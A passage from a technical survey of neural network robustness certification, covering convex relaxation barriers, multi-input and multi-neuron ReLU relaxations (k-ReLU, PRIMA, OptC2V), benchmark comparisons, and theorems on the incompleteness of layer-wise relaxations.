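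Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect of the optimization on 85 queries about MNIST networks from the verification competition. The pre-activation bounds had an average width of 2,028 with IBP, 96 with CROWN and 54 with α-CROWN. The average number of unstable neurons was 634, 302 and 269, respectively. When they computed the bounds with a mixed-integer solver, which is not subject to the barrier, the width dropped to 13 and the number of unstable neurons to 102. They did not run LP-ALL, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 54 and 13 is due to the barrier and how much to α-CROWN's failure to reach it.

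*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) gets tighter bounds than LP-ALL using only triangles. It tightens the bounds on intermediate neurons with constraints on the network's output, which comes after them. In a robustness proof, this amounts to arguing by contradiction. To prove that the max network's output $z$ stays below 1.2 on the unit square, which the triangle relaxation cannot do on its own, assume that some input gives $z \ge 1.2$. The relaxation gives $z \le (x + y + 1)/2$, so $x + y \ge 1.4$. Then $x$ and $y$ are both at least 0.4, and $v = x - y$ lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The chord for this narrower interval gives $z \le (x + y + 0.6)/2$, which is at most 1.3. Repeating the step gives $x + y \ge 1.8$, then $v$ between −0.2 and 0.2, and then $z \le (x + y + 0.2)/2 \le 1.1$. This contradicts the assumption, so the output never reaches 1.2.

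Repeating this enough times would prove any bound above the true maximum of 1, while LP-ALL stays at 3/2. The theorems of Salman and colleagues still hold because they assume pre-activation bounds valid for every input in the region, and the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is valid only for inputs that might violate the property.

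## What is gained by relaxing a neuron with all its inputs, or several neurons together?

The triangle relaxation returns 3/2 for the max network because it allows the spurious point $x = y = 1$, $r = \tfrac12$. Any convex relaxation must allow $r = \tfrac12$ at $x = y = \tfrac12$, because the ReLU outputs 0 at $(x, y) = (0, 1)$ and 1 at $(1, 0)$, and a convex set that contains both cases also contains their midpoint. The triangle uses only the difference $v = x - y$, which is 0 at both $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(1, 1)$, so it must also allow $r = \tfrac12$ at $(1, 1)$.

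A certifier can recover the lost information by relaxing a ReLU together with its inputs (a multi-input relaxation) or by relaxing several ReLUs jointly (a multi-neuron relaxation). Both can give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation, but on different networks.

### One neuron with all its inputs

In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Christian Tjandraatmadja and colleagues drop the variable $v$ and take the convex hull of all pairs of an input vector and the resulting output, with the inputs ranging over a box. For the ReLU in the max network, this hull keeps $r \ge 0$ and $r \ge x - y$ and adds two upper bounds:

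$$r \le x, \qquad r \le 1 - y.$$

The second inequality gives $z = y + r \le 1$, which is exact. Averaging the two gives the triangle's chord, $r \le (x - y + 1)/2$, so the new inequalities are at least as tight as the chord everywhere.

If the hull is recomputed for each box, the multi-input relaxation bounds this network exactly on every box inside the unit square. This is because the output $y + r$ is linear in $x$, $y$ and $r$, so its minimum and maximum over the hull are exact. No finite ReLU network that computes max has this property under the triangle relaxation.

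With more inputs, the difference between the two relaxations can be much larger. Let $v$ be the sum of $n$ inputs between −1 and 1, with $n$ even. If half of the inputs are 1 and the other half are −1, then $v = 0$, where the chord allows an output of $n/2$. The hull allows only the true output, 0, because this input is a corner of the box and so is not a mixture of other points in it.

### Where the inequalities come from

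We can assume that every input $t_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and every weight $w_i$ is at least 0, because we can flip the inputs that have negative weights and rescale. (In the max network, $t_1 = x$, $t_2 = 1 - y$ and $v = t_1 + t_2 - 1$.) The hull's lower side is $r \ge 0$ and $r \ge v$. Its upper side is harder to find. Each point of the cube is a mixture of corners, usually in many ways, and the largest $r$ in the hull at that point is the highest average output among those mixtures. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ corners, so trying all mixtures is impractical.

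A property of the ReLU makes this unnecessary. Switching one input from 0 to 1 raises the output by at least as much when other inputs are already on as when they are off. Functions on sets with such increasing returns are called supermodular, and their negatives are submodular. A standard result about submodular functions shows that the best mixture uses only $n + 1$ corners. These are the corners visited when all inputs start at 0 and are switched on one at a time, from the largest $t_i$ to the smallest.

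For an unstable neuron, $v$ is negative at the start of the path and positive at the end, and it crosses zero when some input $h$ switches on. Inputs that switch on before $h$ don't change the output. Inputs that switch on later, which form a set $I$, each add their full weight. Input $h$ itself adds only the part of its weight that takes $v$ above zero. This gives

$$r \;\le\; F(I)\,t_h + \sum_{i \in I} w_i t_i,$$

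where $F(I)$ is the value of $v$ when the inputs in $I$ are 0 and all others are 1. The hull has one such inequality for each pair $(I, h)$ with $F(I) \ge 0$ and $F(I \cup \{h\}) < 0$.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that a neuron with $d$ nonzero weights has at least $d$ of these inequalities and at most $\lceil d/2 \rceil \binom{d}{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$. For the two inputs of the max network, both bounds are 2. For 100 inputs, the upper bound is about $5 \times 10^{30}$, which is too many inequalities to write down.

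A solver can generate these inequalities as needed instead of writing them all down. Given a candidate point, it sorts the coordinates $t_i$ and follows the path to find the tightest inequality at that point. If the candidate satisfies that inequality, it satisfies all of them. Otherwise the solver adds the inequality to the linear program and solves again. At the spurious point $x = y = 1$, $r = \tfrac12$, we have $t_1 = 1$ and $t_2 = 0$, so the path switches on $t_1$ first. The tightest inequality is $r \le t_2 = 1 - y = 0$, which excludes the point. Sorting takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps, and a weighted-median calculation reduces this to order $n$. In theory, the linear program with all the inequalities can therefore be solved in polynomial time.

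Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two certifiers on this procedure. OptC2V starts from the triangle's linear program and, in each of three rounds, adds the most violated inequality at each neuron. FastC2V avoids linear programming. It runs DeepPoly's backward substitution once, reconstructs the values of the hidden neurons at the optimum, replaces the chord with a violated inequality wherever it finds one, and substitutes backwards again.

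### Earlier and smaller versions

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) had already described this hull for exact solvers, using one binary variable per ReLU to record whether the neuron is on. If that variable may take any value between 0 and 1, the formulation reduces to the convex hull. The formulation has exponentially many inequalities, but a violated one can be found in linear time. Adding inequalities found by this search made a leading solver seven times faster on smaller verification problems. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues (2020) eliminated the extra variable, which makes the inequalities usable in backward substitution.

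One can also approximate the hull. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) divides a neuron's inputs into groups and treats each group's contribution to $v$ as a unit. One group per input gives the full hull, and fewer groups give a smaller formulation with a looser relaxation.

The number of inequalities is exponential because the inputs range over a box. If the inputs are instead non-negative and sum to 1, they lie in a simplex. Each point of a simplex is a mixture of its corners in only one way, so the upper side of the hull is a single inequality, $r \le \sum_i x_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i + b)$. Harkirat Behl and colleagues used this in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (2021) to build a tight relaxation whose size grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

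The multi-input hull has a weakness in deeper layers because it is built from the ranges of the neuron's inputs and does not use any tighter bounds on $v$. Backward substitution often gives a narrower range for $v$ than interval arithmetic on those inputs. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the new inequalities, without tighter bounds on $v$, are looser than the triangle. Certifiers therefore keep the triangle's inequalities and add the new ones.

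### Two meanings of "single-neuron"

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call their multi-input relaxation "single-neuron" because it handles one ReLU at a time. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the multi-neuron methods. The barrier theorems of Salman and colleagues use "single-neuron" more narrowly, for relaxations that constrain a ReLU's output only through its own scalar input $v$. The multi-input relaxation falls outside this definition, so its improved bounds don't contradict the theorems.

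### Two neurons at once

Consider again the sum of $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 2, and DeepPoly returns 3. Let $v_1 = a + b$ and $v_2 = a - b$. Each ranges from −2 to 2, but they can't both be 2, since that would need $a = 2$. In fact

$$|v_1| + |v_2| = 2\max(|a|, |b|) \le 2,$$

so the possible pairs fill a diamond with half the area of the surrounding box.

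Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019), use this diamond to introduce their method, k-ReLU. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(v) = (v + |v|)/2$, every point of the diamond satisfies

$$p + q = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2} + \frac{|v_1| + |v_2|}{2} \;\le\; \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2} + 1.$$

Adding the two chords gives the same formula with 2 in place of 1. Because $(v_1 + v_2)/2 = a \le 1$, the joint inequality bounds the sum by 2, which is exact, while the triangles bound it by 3. Singh and colleagues verify a network whose output is $p + 2q$. The triangles bound this output by 5, and the joint inequality lowers the bound to 4, the true maximum.

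The multi-input relaxation would also be exact on this network, because it includes $p \le 1 + b$ and $q \le 1 - b$. The two approaches come apart on other examples. For a single input $v$ between −1 and 1, the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-v) - v$$

is always 0. With only one input, the multi-input hull is just the triangle, which allows a value of ½ at $v = 0$. A joint relaxation knows that the two pre-activations sum to 0, and it gets the exact answer. On the max network the advantage is reversed. That network has only one unstable ReLU, and PRIMA leaves stable neurons out of its groups, so the joint constraints add nothing and the bound stays at 3/2. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches.

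### Choosing groups and computing their hulls

A real layer has hundreds or thousands of ReLUs, so k-ReLU divides the unstable ones into groups of $k$. It groups neurons with large triangles together, because they have the most error to remove. For each group it then takes the following steps:

1. It uses DeepPoly to bound every sum of the group's pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives $3^k - 1$ inequalities, which describe a shape called an octahedron. For the two neurons above, the shape is the diamond.
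2. It cuts the octahedron into $2^k$ pieces according to which neurons are on. Within a piece, every output is either 0 or equal to its input.
3. It computes the convex hull of all the pieces in the $2k$-dimensional space of inputs and outputs, and adds the resulting inequalities to the linear program.

The computation required grows quickly with $k$, because the number of pieces doubles with each additional neuron and computing an exact convex hull takes exponentially more work as the dimension increases. Singh and colleagues compute exact hulls only for groups of two or three neurons. For a group of five, they combine the constraints from all ten subsets of three.

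PRIMA makes each group cheaper, so that a certifier can use many more of them. Its groups overlap, whereas those of k-ReLU are mostly disjoint, so one neuron can appear in joint constraints with many others. It also builds each hull gradually, adding one output at a time. In the diamond, it first splits at $v_1 = 0$ and finds the hull for $q$ in each half:

$$q \le 1 + \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2} \;\;(v_1 \le 0), \qquad q \le 1 + \frac{v_2 - v_1}{2} \;\;(v_1 \ge 0).$$

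It then adds $p$, which is 0 in the left half and $v_1$ in the right half. In both halves the inequality becomes $p + q \le 1 + (v_1 + v_2)/2$, the joint constraint from before. The first step needs only three dimensions, although the final hull has four.

PRIMA computes the hulls with an approximate algorithm that takes polynomial time and is exact in up to three dimensions. It may miss some of the tightest inequalities, but the ones it returns are always valid. In the 2021 preprint of *PRIMA*, Müller and colleagues report that a standard hull computation for one group of four ReLUs takes several minutes, while theirs takes less than 50 milliseconds. They still found that many small groups work better than fewer large ones, and they used groups of three in all their experiments.

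### Results from 2019 to 2021

The table compares these methods on a shared set of test networks. It gives the number of images verified among the first 1,000 test images, with the average seconds per image in brackets. The first four networks classify MNIST digits and had ordinary training. In their names, the number of layers comes before the × and the layer width after it. The last is a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with adversarial training.

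| Method | 6×100 | 9×100 | 6×200 | 9×200 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7) | 182 (1.4) | 292 (2.4) | 259 (5.6) | 359 (2.8) |
| Triangle, linear program | 201 (51) | 223 (386) | 344 (218) | 307 (2,825) | 373 (38) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7) | 269 (19) | 477 (25) | 392 (57) | 390 (15) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137) | 384 (759) | 601 (403) | 528 (3,451) | 398 (105) |
| kPoly (k-ReLU) | 441 (307) | 369 (171) | 574 (187) | 506 (464) | 399 (86) |
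| PRIMA, preprint | 510 (159) | 428 (301) | 690 (224) | 624 (395) | 446 (13) |
| No attack found | 842 | 820 | 901 | 911 | 482 |

The first four rows come from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, the kPoly row from Singh and colleagues, and the PRIMA row from its preprint. The experiments ran on different computers, so small differences in time mean little.

The triangle row is equivalent to LP-ALL, the best that the barrier allows. FastC2V, which uses one well-chosen inequality per neuron, verifies more images than the optimally solved triangle relaxation on all five networks, and on 9×200 it takes a fiftieth of the time. On the MNIST networks, OptC2V takes 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as the triangle's linear program and verifies 70 to 110 per cent more images.

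The contribution of joint constraints to the success of kPoly and PRIMA is harder to measure, because on the four MNIST networks both also use a mixed-integer solver to tighten the bounds in the second ReLU layer, and the barrier doesn't apply to such a solver. Singh and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on 100 images with a convolutional MNIST network, without tightening the hidden bounds. Their verifier proved 20 images robust with triangles and 35 with joint constraints. With randomly formed groups it still proved 34, so the choice of groups mattered little on this network.

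They also measured the volume of the box of possible outputs for the 9×200 network. It fell from $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ with triangles to $5.1 \times 10^{7}$ with pairs of neurons and $3.0 \times 10^{5}$ with groups of three. These ratios are so large partly because the box has ten dimensions, one for each digit. On average, each output's range shrank about fivefold with pairs and eightfold with groups of three.

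As with the triangle, the results depend on how the network was trained. On a larger MNIST network that was trained to be certifiable, the triangle's linear program verified 743 images, OptC2V 771 and PRIMA 775, and attacks failed on 804. A tighter relaxation could therefore gain little, but the network classified only 929 of the 1,000 images correctly, the fewest of any MNIST network in the preprint.

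PRIMA also handles curved activations, which k-ReLU and the multi-input hull do not. On eight MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, it verified 14 to 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly. On one tanh network, it verified 52 images, compared with 18 for DeepPoly. The preprint also reports bounds on the steering angle predicted by a driving network with more than 100,000 neurons. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the certified range was on average 16.54 degrees wide with PRIMA, compared with 19.63 degrees with a fast DeepPoly implementation.

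On the ordinarily trained networks, PRIMA leaves between 211 and 392 images that it can't verify and that no attack has broken. Some of these images may not be robust, but others could be robust images that PRIMA fails to verify because it is incomplete. *On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies in theory how much any joint relaxation can prove.

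### Faster solvers for the multi-input relaxation

OptC2V needs almost an hour per image on the 9×200 network because it relies on a general-purpose solver. De Palma and colleagues designed two solvers for graphics processors, Active Set and Saddle Point. Both work in the dual, which has a penalty weight for each of the relaxation's exponentially many inequalities. Active Set starts from the triangle relaxation and keeps weights for only a few of the additional inequalities, up to seven per neuron in their experiments. Saddle Point stores only certain sums of the weights, so its memory use grows linearly with network size.

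On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Active Set gave better average bounds than the commercial solver Gurobi did with one additional inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. The hardware accounts for part of the speed-up, but Active Set also gave better bounds in less time on a CPU. Saddle Point is most useful when memory is limited. On a network with two hidden layers of 7,000 neurons, Active Set could fit only one additional inequality per neuron in memory, and Saddle Point reached tighter bounds.

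Tighter bounds take longer to compute, so De Palma and colleagues also tested whether these bounds save time overall when a verifier splits a query into cases. They used 100 queries on each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per query. The table shows the average time and the share of queries that timed out.

| Bounds used | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 827 s, 19% | 534 s, 12% | 253 s, 4% |
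| Multi-input, Active Set | 422 s, 7% | 170 s, 3% | 227 s, 2% |
| Xu and colleagues' verifier | 712 s, 16% | 351 s, 8% | 57 s, 1% |

On the Base network, the tighter relaxation cut the average number of cases about sevenfold, from 68,582 to 9,472, but only halved the time because each case took longer. On the Deep network, it saved little time, and the verifier of Xu and colleagues, whose bounds take less computation, was four times faster. The choice of queries also favoured tight relaxations, since it excluded any that the triangle relaxation could prove without splitting.

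### Euclidean perturbations in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has applied the same idea to a ball of inputs, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than the change to each pixel. Fast certifiers such as α-CROWN do badly here because they enclose each layer's pre-activations in a box. The corners of a box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 10 times as far in a layer of 100 neurons.

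SDP-CROWN, published in 2025, intersects the box with an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. It derives its linear bounds from semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization that is usually too slow for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that this method loses precision because a weight matrix usually tilts and stretches an ellipsoid, and an aligned ellipsoid that encloses a thin, tilted one can be far too wide in some directions. SDP-CROWN works well on networks whose training limits how fast their outputs can change, but much less well on others.

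Their new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted shape by describing a layer's pre-activations as the image of the previous layer's set under the weight matrix, just as the diamond above is the image of a square. This description is exact in the first layer, and in later layers its only error comes from the sets before them. The method also optimizes the slopes of its linear bounds to fit the smaller region. Enforcing the full semidefinite condition would be too slow, so Chiu and colleagues use a stricter one that a graphics processor can check quickly.

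They tested it on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks whose training did not include such limits. Compared with the best earlier methods, it improved verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 per cent, and by 27 to 63.5 per cent when combined with branch and bound. These gains are for Euclidean perturbations, so they can't be compared with the counts for kPoly and PRIMA, where every pixel can change independently.

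## Do multi-neuron relaxations close the gap to exact verification?

k-ReLU and PRIMA relax small groups of neurons because the convex hulls of larger groups take too long to compute. With unlimited computing time, a certifier could relax a whole layer jointly, or several layers. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that this still leaves a gap. Whatever number of adjacent layers a certifier relaxes together, and whatever fixed fraction of them below 1, it gets inexact bounds on some network. They presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 and called the result the "universal convex barrier".

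### The strongest layer-wise relaxation

Mao and colleagues count affine maps and ReLUs as separate layers, so a network with two hidden layers has five layers in total. Let $h^{(0)}$ be the input and $h^{(i)}$ the vector that leaves layer $i$. A layer-wise relaxation uses only constraints that relate $h^{(i)}$ to $h^{(i+1)}$. The strongest one, $\mathcal{P}_1$, works forward from the input box. If $S_i$ is the convex set of values that it allows for $h^{(i)}$, its constraint on the next layer is

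$$\big(h^{(i)}, h^{(i+1)}\big) \in \mathrm{conv}\big\{(s, \text{layer}_{i+1}(s)) : s \in S_i\big\},$$

where conv denotes the convex hull. The values of $h^{(i+1)}$ that satisfy this constraint form $S_{i+1}$. After the last layer, a linear program over all the constraints gives the bounds.

An affine layer adds no error, because it maps a convex set to a convex set. At a ReLU layer, $\mathcal{P}_1$ relaxes all the neurons together over the exact shape of $S_i$ instead of a box around it. The theorems of Salman and colleagues don't apply to $\mathcal{P}_1$, because they concern relaxations that use only the separate range of each pre-activation. The joint constraints of k-ReLU and PRIMA also relate a ReLU layer's inputs to its outputs, so they can't be tighter than $\mathcal{P}_1$.

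$\mathcal{P}_1$ is exact on a network with one hidden layer. The set of possible pre-activations is convex and the output is an affine function of the hidden neurons, so taking the convex hull doesn't change the output's minimum or maximum. One hidden layer is enough to compute any CPWL function of a single variable, so multi-neuron relaxations can bound all such functions precisely, as Baader and colleagues found. But Froese and colleagues proved that verification is coNP-hard even for one hidden layer, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute $\mathcal{P}_1$ in general unless P = NP. The incompleteness theorems are about what $\mathcal{P}_1$ would return if someone could compute it, regardless of how long that would take.

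### A network with inexact bounds

A counterexample needs at least two hidden layers. The one that Mao and colleagues give has two inputs between −1 and 1:

$$v_1 = -x_1 - \tfrac32 x_2 - \tfrac12, \qquad v_2 = -x_1 + \tfrac32 x_2 - \tfrac12, \qquad u = \mathrm{ReLU}(v),$$

$$f = |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|.$$

The second hidden layer computes the absolute values, using $|t| = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$.

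The sum $v_1 + v_2$ equals $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1. If both pre-activations are positive, then $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$. If only $v_1$ is positive, then $u = (v_1, 0)$, and $v_1$ can be as large as 2. The set $U$ of possible values of $u$ is therefore the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, together with the line segments from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$ and from $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$.

On the triangle, $f = 2 - (u_1 + u_2)$, which is at least 1. At a point $(s, 0)$ on the first segment, $f = (s - 1) + 1 = s$, which is also at least 1. The second segment gives the same values by symmetry, so the true minimum of $f$ is 1 and its true maximum is 2.

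The input $(-1,-1)$ produces $u = (2,0)$, and $(-1,1)$ produces $u = (0,2)$. A convex set that contains both outputs must contain their midpoint, $(1,1)$, where $f$ would be 0. The network never produces $(1,1)$. The midpoint of the two inputs, $(-1,0)$, gives $u = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. But $\mathcal{P}_1$ must pass a convex set to the next layer, so that set includes $(1,1)$ and $\mathcal{P}_1$ returns a lower bound of 0.

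The part of the network after $u$ has only one hidden layer, so $\mathcal{P}_1$ makes no further error there. It bounds the output between 0 and 2, but the true range is 1 to 2. The triangle relaxation gives the same bounds, so on this network relaxing each layer jointly is no better than relaxing each neuron separately. No layer-wise relaxation can prove that the output exceeds ½, even though it is always at least 1.

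### Why later layers cannot repair the error

Mao and colleagues generalize the example with two lemmas. The first is that constraints on later layers never shrink the set of values that $\mathcal{P}_1$ allows at an earlier layer. $\mathcal{P}_1$ builds its constraints for the layers after $u$ from the set of values it allows at $u$. These constraints must be sound for every value in that set, including the spurious ones, so each value has a continuation through to the output and remains allowed.

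The second lemma follows from the first. Split a network at any hidden layer into a first part $f_1$ and a second part $f_2$. Then, for an input region $X$,

$$\text{lower bound from } \mathcal{P}_1 \;\le\; \min_{u \,\in\, \mathrm{conv}(f_1(X))} f_2(u),$$

and the corresponding inequality holds for the upper bound. The best that $\mathcal{P}_1$ can do is to compute the exact convex hull of what $f_1$ produces and then bound $f_2$ exactly over that hull. If $f_2$ takes its minimum over the hull only at points that $f_1$ never produces, the lower bound is too low.

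Both lemmas concern constraints that hold for every input in the region. They don't apply to the earlier proof by contradiction on the max network, because that proof adds the constraint $f \le \tfrac12$, which only a counterexample would satisfy. Under this constraint, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are each at least ½, and their sum is at least 3/2. For the first ReLU layer, $\mathcal{P}_1$ includes the constraint $v_1 + \tfrac32 u_2 \le 2$, so $v_1 \le \tfrac54$, and by symmetry $v_2 \le \tfrac54$. Since $v_1 + v_2 \le 1$, these narrower ranges imply $u_1 + u_2 \le \tfrac54$, which contradicts the sum of at least 3/2. The output therefore exceeds ½, which $\mathcal{P}_1$ couldn't prove in a single forward pass.

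### How large the error can be

Mao and colleagues prove that for any input polytope with more than one point, and any number $T$, some network has a $\mathcal{P}_1$ lower bound that is at least $T$ below its true minimum. Their proof needs only one direction of the input region. The first layer maps that direction to a number $t$ between −1 and 1, and the network then computes

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(t+1), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(t), \qquad f = 2T\,|u_1 - 1| + 2T\,|u_2 - \tfrac12|.$$

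As $t$ increases, $u$ moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and then to $(2,1)$. The smallest value of $f$ along this path is $T$. The midpoint of the path's endpoints is $(1, \tfrac12)$, where $f$ would be 0, so $\mathcal{P}_1$ returns at most 0. Negating the output gives a network whose upper bound is too high by the same amount. The proof applies even to very small regions because the network is chosen after the region.

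The size of $T$ means little by itself. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 makes the error 100 times as large, but it does the same to the true values, so the relaxation can prove exactly the same statements about the sign of the output. The relative error is more informative, and this too can be arbitrarily large: Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio between the width of $\mathcal{P}_1$'s range and the width of the true range has no upper limit. A small network shows why. For $x$ between −1 and 1, let

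$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)\big).$$

Since $1 - x$ is never negative, the inner ReLU leaves it unchanged and $g$ is always 0. In the first hidden layer, the pair $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x))$ is $(0,2)$ at $x = -1$ and $(1,0)$ at $x = 1$. Their midpoint is $(\tfrac12, 1)$, where the rest of the network would output ½. So $\mathcal{P}_1$ returns a range of 0 to ½ instead of exactly 0.

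### Relaxing several layers at once

The error in these examples arises because the constraints before $u$ and the constraints after it have only $u$ in common. One might hope to avoid it by relaxing both sides together. The relaxation $\mathcal{P}_r$ does this for every block of $r$ adjacent layers:

$$\big(h^{(i)}, \dots, h^{(i+r)}\big) \in \mathrm{conv}\big\{\text{all runs of layers } i+1 \text{ to } i+r \text{ that start in } S_i\big\}.$$

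The blocks overlap, and the linear program uses all their constraints at once. No relaxation limited to $r$ adjacent layers can be tighter. The multi-input hull from the previous section relates the values before an affine layer to the output of the ReLU after it, so it can't be tighter than $\mathcal{P}_2$.

The table gives the bounds that several relaxations return for the two-input counterexample.

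| Relaxation | Range for $f$ |
|---|---|
| IBP | 0 to 4 |
| Triangle | 0 to 2 |
| $\mathcal{P}_1$ | 0 to 2 |
| $\mathcal{P}_2$ | 0 to 2 |
| $\mathcal{P}_3$ | 1 to 2 |
| Exact | 1 to 2 |

$\mathcal{P}_3$ is exact because one of its blocks extends from $v$ to the output of the second ReLU layer. For every input to that block, the second layer's outputs sum to at least 1. This inequality is linear, so it also holds on the convex hull.

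Mao and colleagues restore the error by inserting layers that copy $u$ unchanged, until no block reaches from one side to the other. They compare the method to the pumping lemma, a tool from the theory of formal languages that lengthens a string by repeating part of it. Even relaxations whose blocks grow with the network fail in this way. Suppose a certifier relaxes a fraction $\alpha$ of the layers at a time, so that $r = \lfloor \alpha L \rfloor$ in a network with $L$ layers. If $f_1$ has $L_1$ layers and $f_2$ has $L_2$, Mao and colleagues extend the network to

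$$L = \left\lceil \max\left(\frac{1}{\alpha},\; \frac{L_1 + L_2 + 1}{1 - \alpha}\right) \right\rceil$$

layers, which leaves room for at least $r + 1$ copying layers. In the counterexample $L_1 = 2$ and $L_2 = 3$, so the formula gives these sizes:

| Fraction of layers per block | Total layers | Copying layers | Layers per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 55 | 54 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 595 | 594 |

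In each case, the relaxation can bound $f_1$ and $f_2$ exactly when they are taken separately, but not their composition, because it only constrains the vector passed between them to lie in the convex hull of $U$. The absolute and relative errors can again be arbitrarily large.

### How much depends on the padding?

Only five of the 600 layers in the last row do more than copy values, and a preprocessor could easily find the other 595. Even interval bounds are enough to show that the copied values are never negative, so the ReLUs that copy them are stable. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) describes how exact verifiers set such a neuron's output equal to its input, without a binary variable. The copying layers are then all affine, so a certifier can merge them into the next affine layer. This restores the original five-layer network, on which $\mathcal{P}_3$ is exact.

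For small fractions, the theorem doesn't need any padding. If $\alpha$ is less than 3/5, a block in the five-layer network has at most two layers, and $\mathcal{P}_2$ already fails there. For larger fractions, the proof does rely on inserted layers, but they don't have to be copies. Consider a hidden layer that takes a vector $c$ and computes

$$c_i' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(c_i - \tfrac12(2 - c_1 - c_2)\big), \qquad i = 1, 2.$$

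We can insert any number of these layers after $u$. On $U$ the coordinates add up to at most 2, so each layer subtracts a non-negative amount from both coordinates and replaces any negative result with 0. The resulting vector is always in $U$, so the final output is still at least 1. Both ReLUs are unstable because their pre-activations are −1 at $c = (0,0)$ and can be as large as 2, so a preprocessor that looks for stable neurons would find nothing to remove.

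But these layers don't help the relaxation. The vectors $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$ each have coordinates summing to 2, so every inserted layer leaves them unchanged. Averaging the runs through $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ therefore gives $(1,1)$ at every inserted layer, and a run that starts at $(1,1)$ also stays there. To exclude this point, a block would have to span the $L - 2$ layers from $v$ to the output of the last ReLU layer. Any smaller block leaves the lower bound at 0. With $\alpha = 0.9$, eight inserted hidden layers are enough, for a total of 21 layers.

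So the incompleteness doesn't come only from padding that a simple preprocessor would remove. A more powerful preprocessor might still simplify this network, since the inserted layers do little except shrink some vectors. The example leaves open whether some simplification method, followed by a relaxation of most of the layers, would always be exact.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Networks with curved activations can't reproduce the counterexamples exactly, but they can approximate them. For $\mathcal{P}_1$, Mao and colleagues start with an $f_1$ whose possible outputs form a nonconvex set, with some point of the convex hull at distance $\Delta$ from the set. A sigmoid or tanh network can approximate $f_1$ to within $\Delta/4$. This moves the set and its hull by at most $\Delta/4$ each, so some point of the new hull is still at least $\Delta/2$ from the new set. The rest of the network approximates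 a multiple of the distance to that point. As before, $\mathcal{P}_1$ allows the point and returns a bound that is too low.

For blocks of several layers, the inserted layers can copy their inputs only approximately. Mao and colleagues make the $k$-th copy accurate to within $\varepsilon/(2k^2)$, so the total error stays below $\varepsilon$ however many layers they insert. This step is more delicate than for ReLU networks, because a close approximation to a copy does not by itself stop information from passing between blocks. If a copying layer is slightly curved, the average of its outputs at two points differs from its output at their midpoint, and a convex hull computed in exact arithmetic can reflect that difference.

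In their conference poster, Mao and colleagues state the result for every non-polynomial activation. In the current paper, they extend it only to activations that meet certain conditions, as sigmoid and tanh do, and only for the absolute error. They have also formalized all their theorems in the proof checker Lean.

### How universal is the barrier?

The theorems show that for any relaxation scheme fixed in advance, some network gets inexact bounds. The scheme that gives exact bounds can still be chosen once the network is known. For a network with $L$ layers, $\mathcal{P}_L$ is exact because it takes the convex hull of all complete runs from input to output, and the smallest output in that hull is the true minimum. If the network begins and ends with an affine layer, $\mathcal{P}_{L-2}$ is enough, since those two layers add no error.

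On the poster, Mao and colleagues write that convex relaxations can't be complete "even with arbitrary computational resources". Taken literally, this is too strong, because relaxing the whole network at once is a complete convex relaxation and needs only finite computation for any given network. In the paper, they more carefully refer to a fixed relaxation with finite resources. The theorems exclude schemes that never relax more than a set number of layers together, or more than a set fraction of them below 1. "Universal" fairly describes the range of schemes, which includes every layer-wise and cross-layer method of that kind, but it doesn't mean that every network is affected.

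The theorems also don't show that any particular network is hard to verify. The two-input counterexample has only six ReLUs, so an exact solver has to check at most 64 combinations of on and off states. The loose bounds come from the network's structure rather than the function it computes, since for a given input region another network can compute the same function with exact bounds under $\mathcal{P}_1$.

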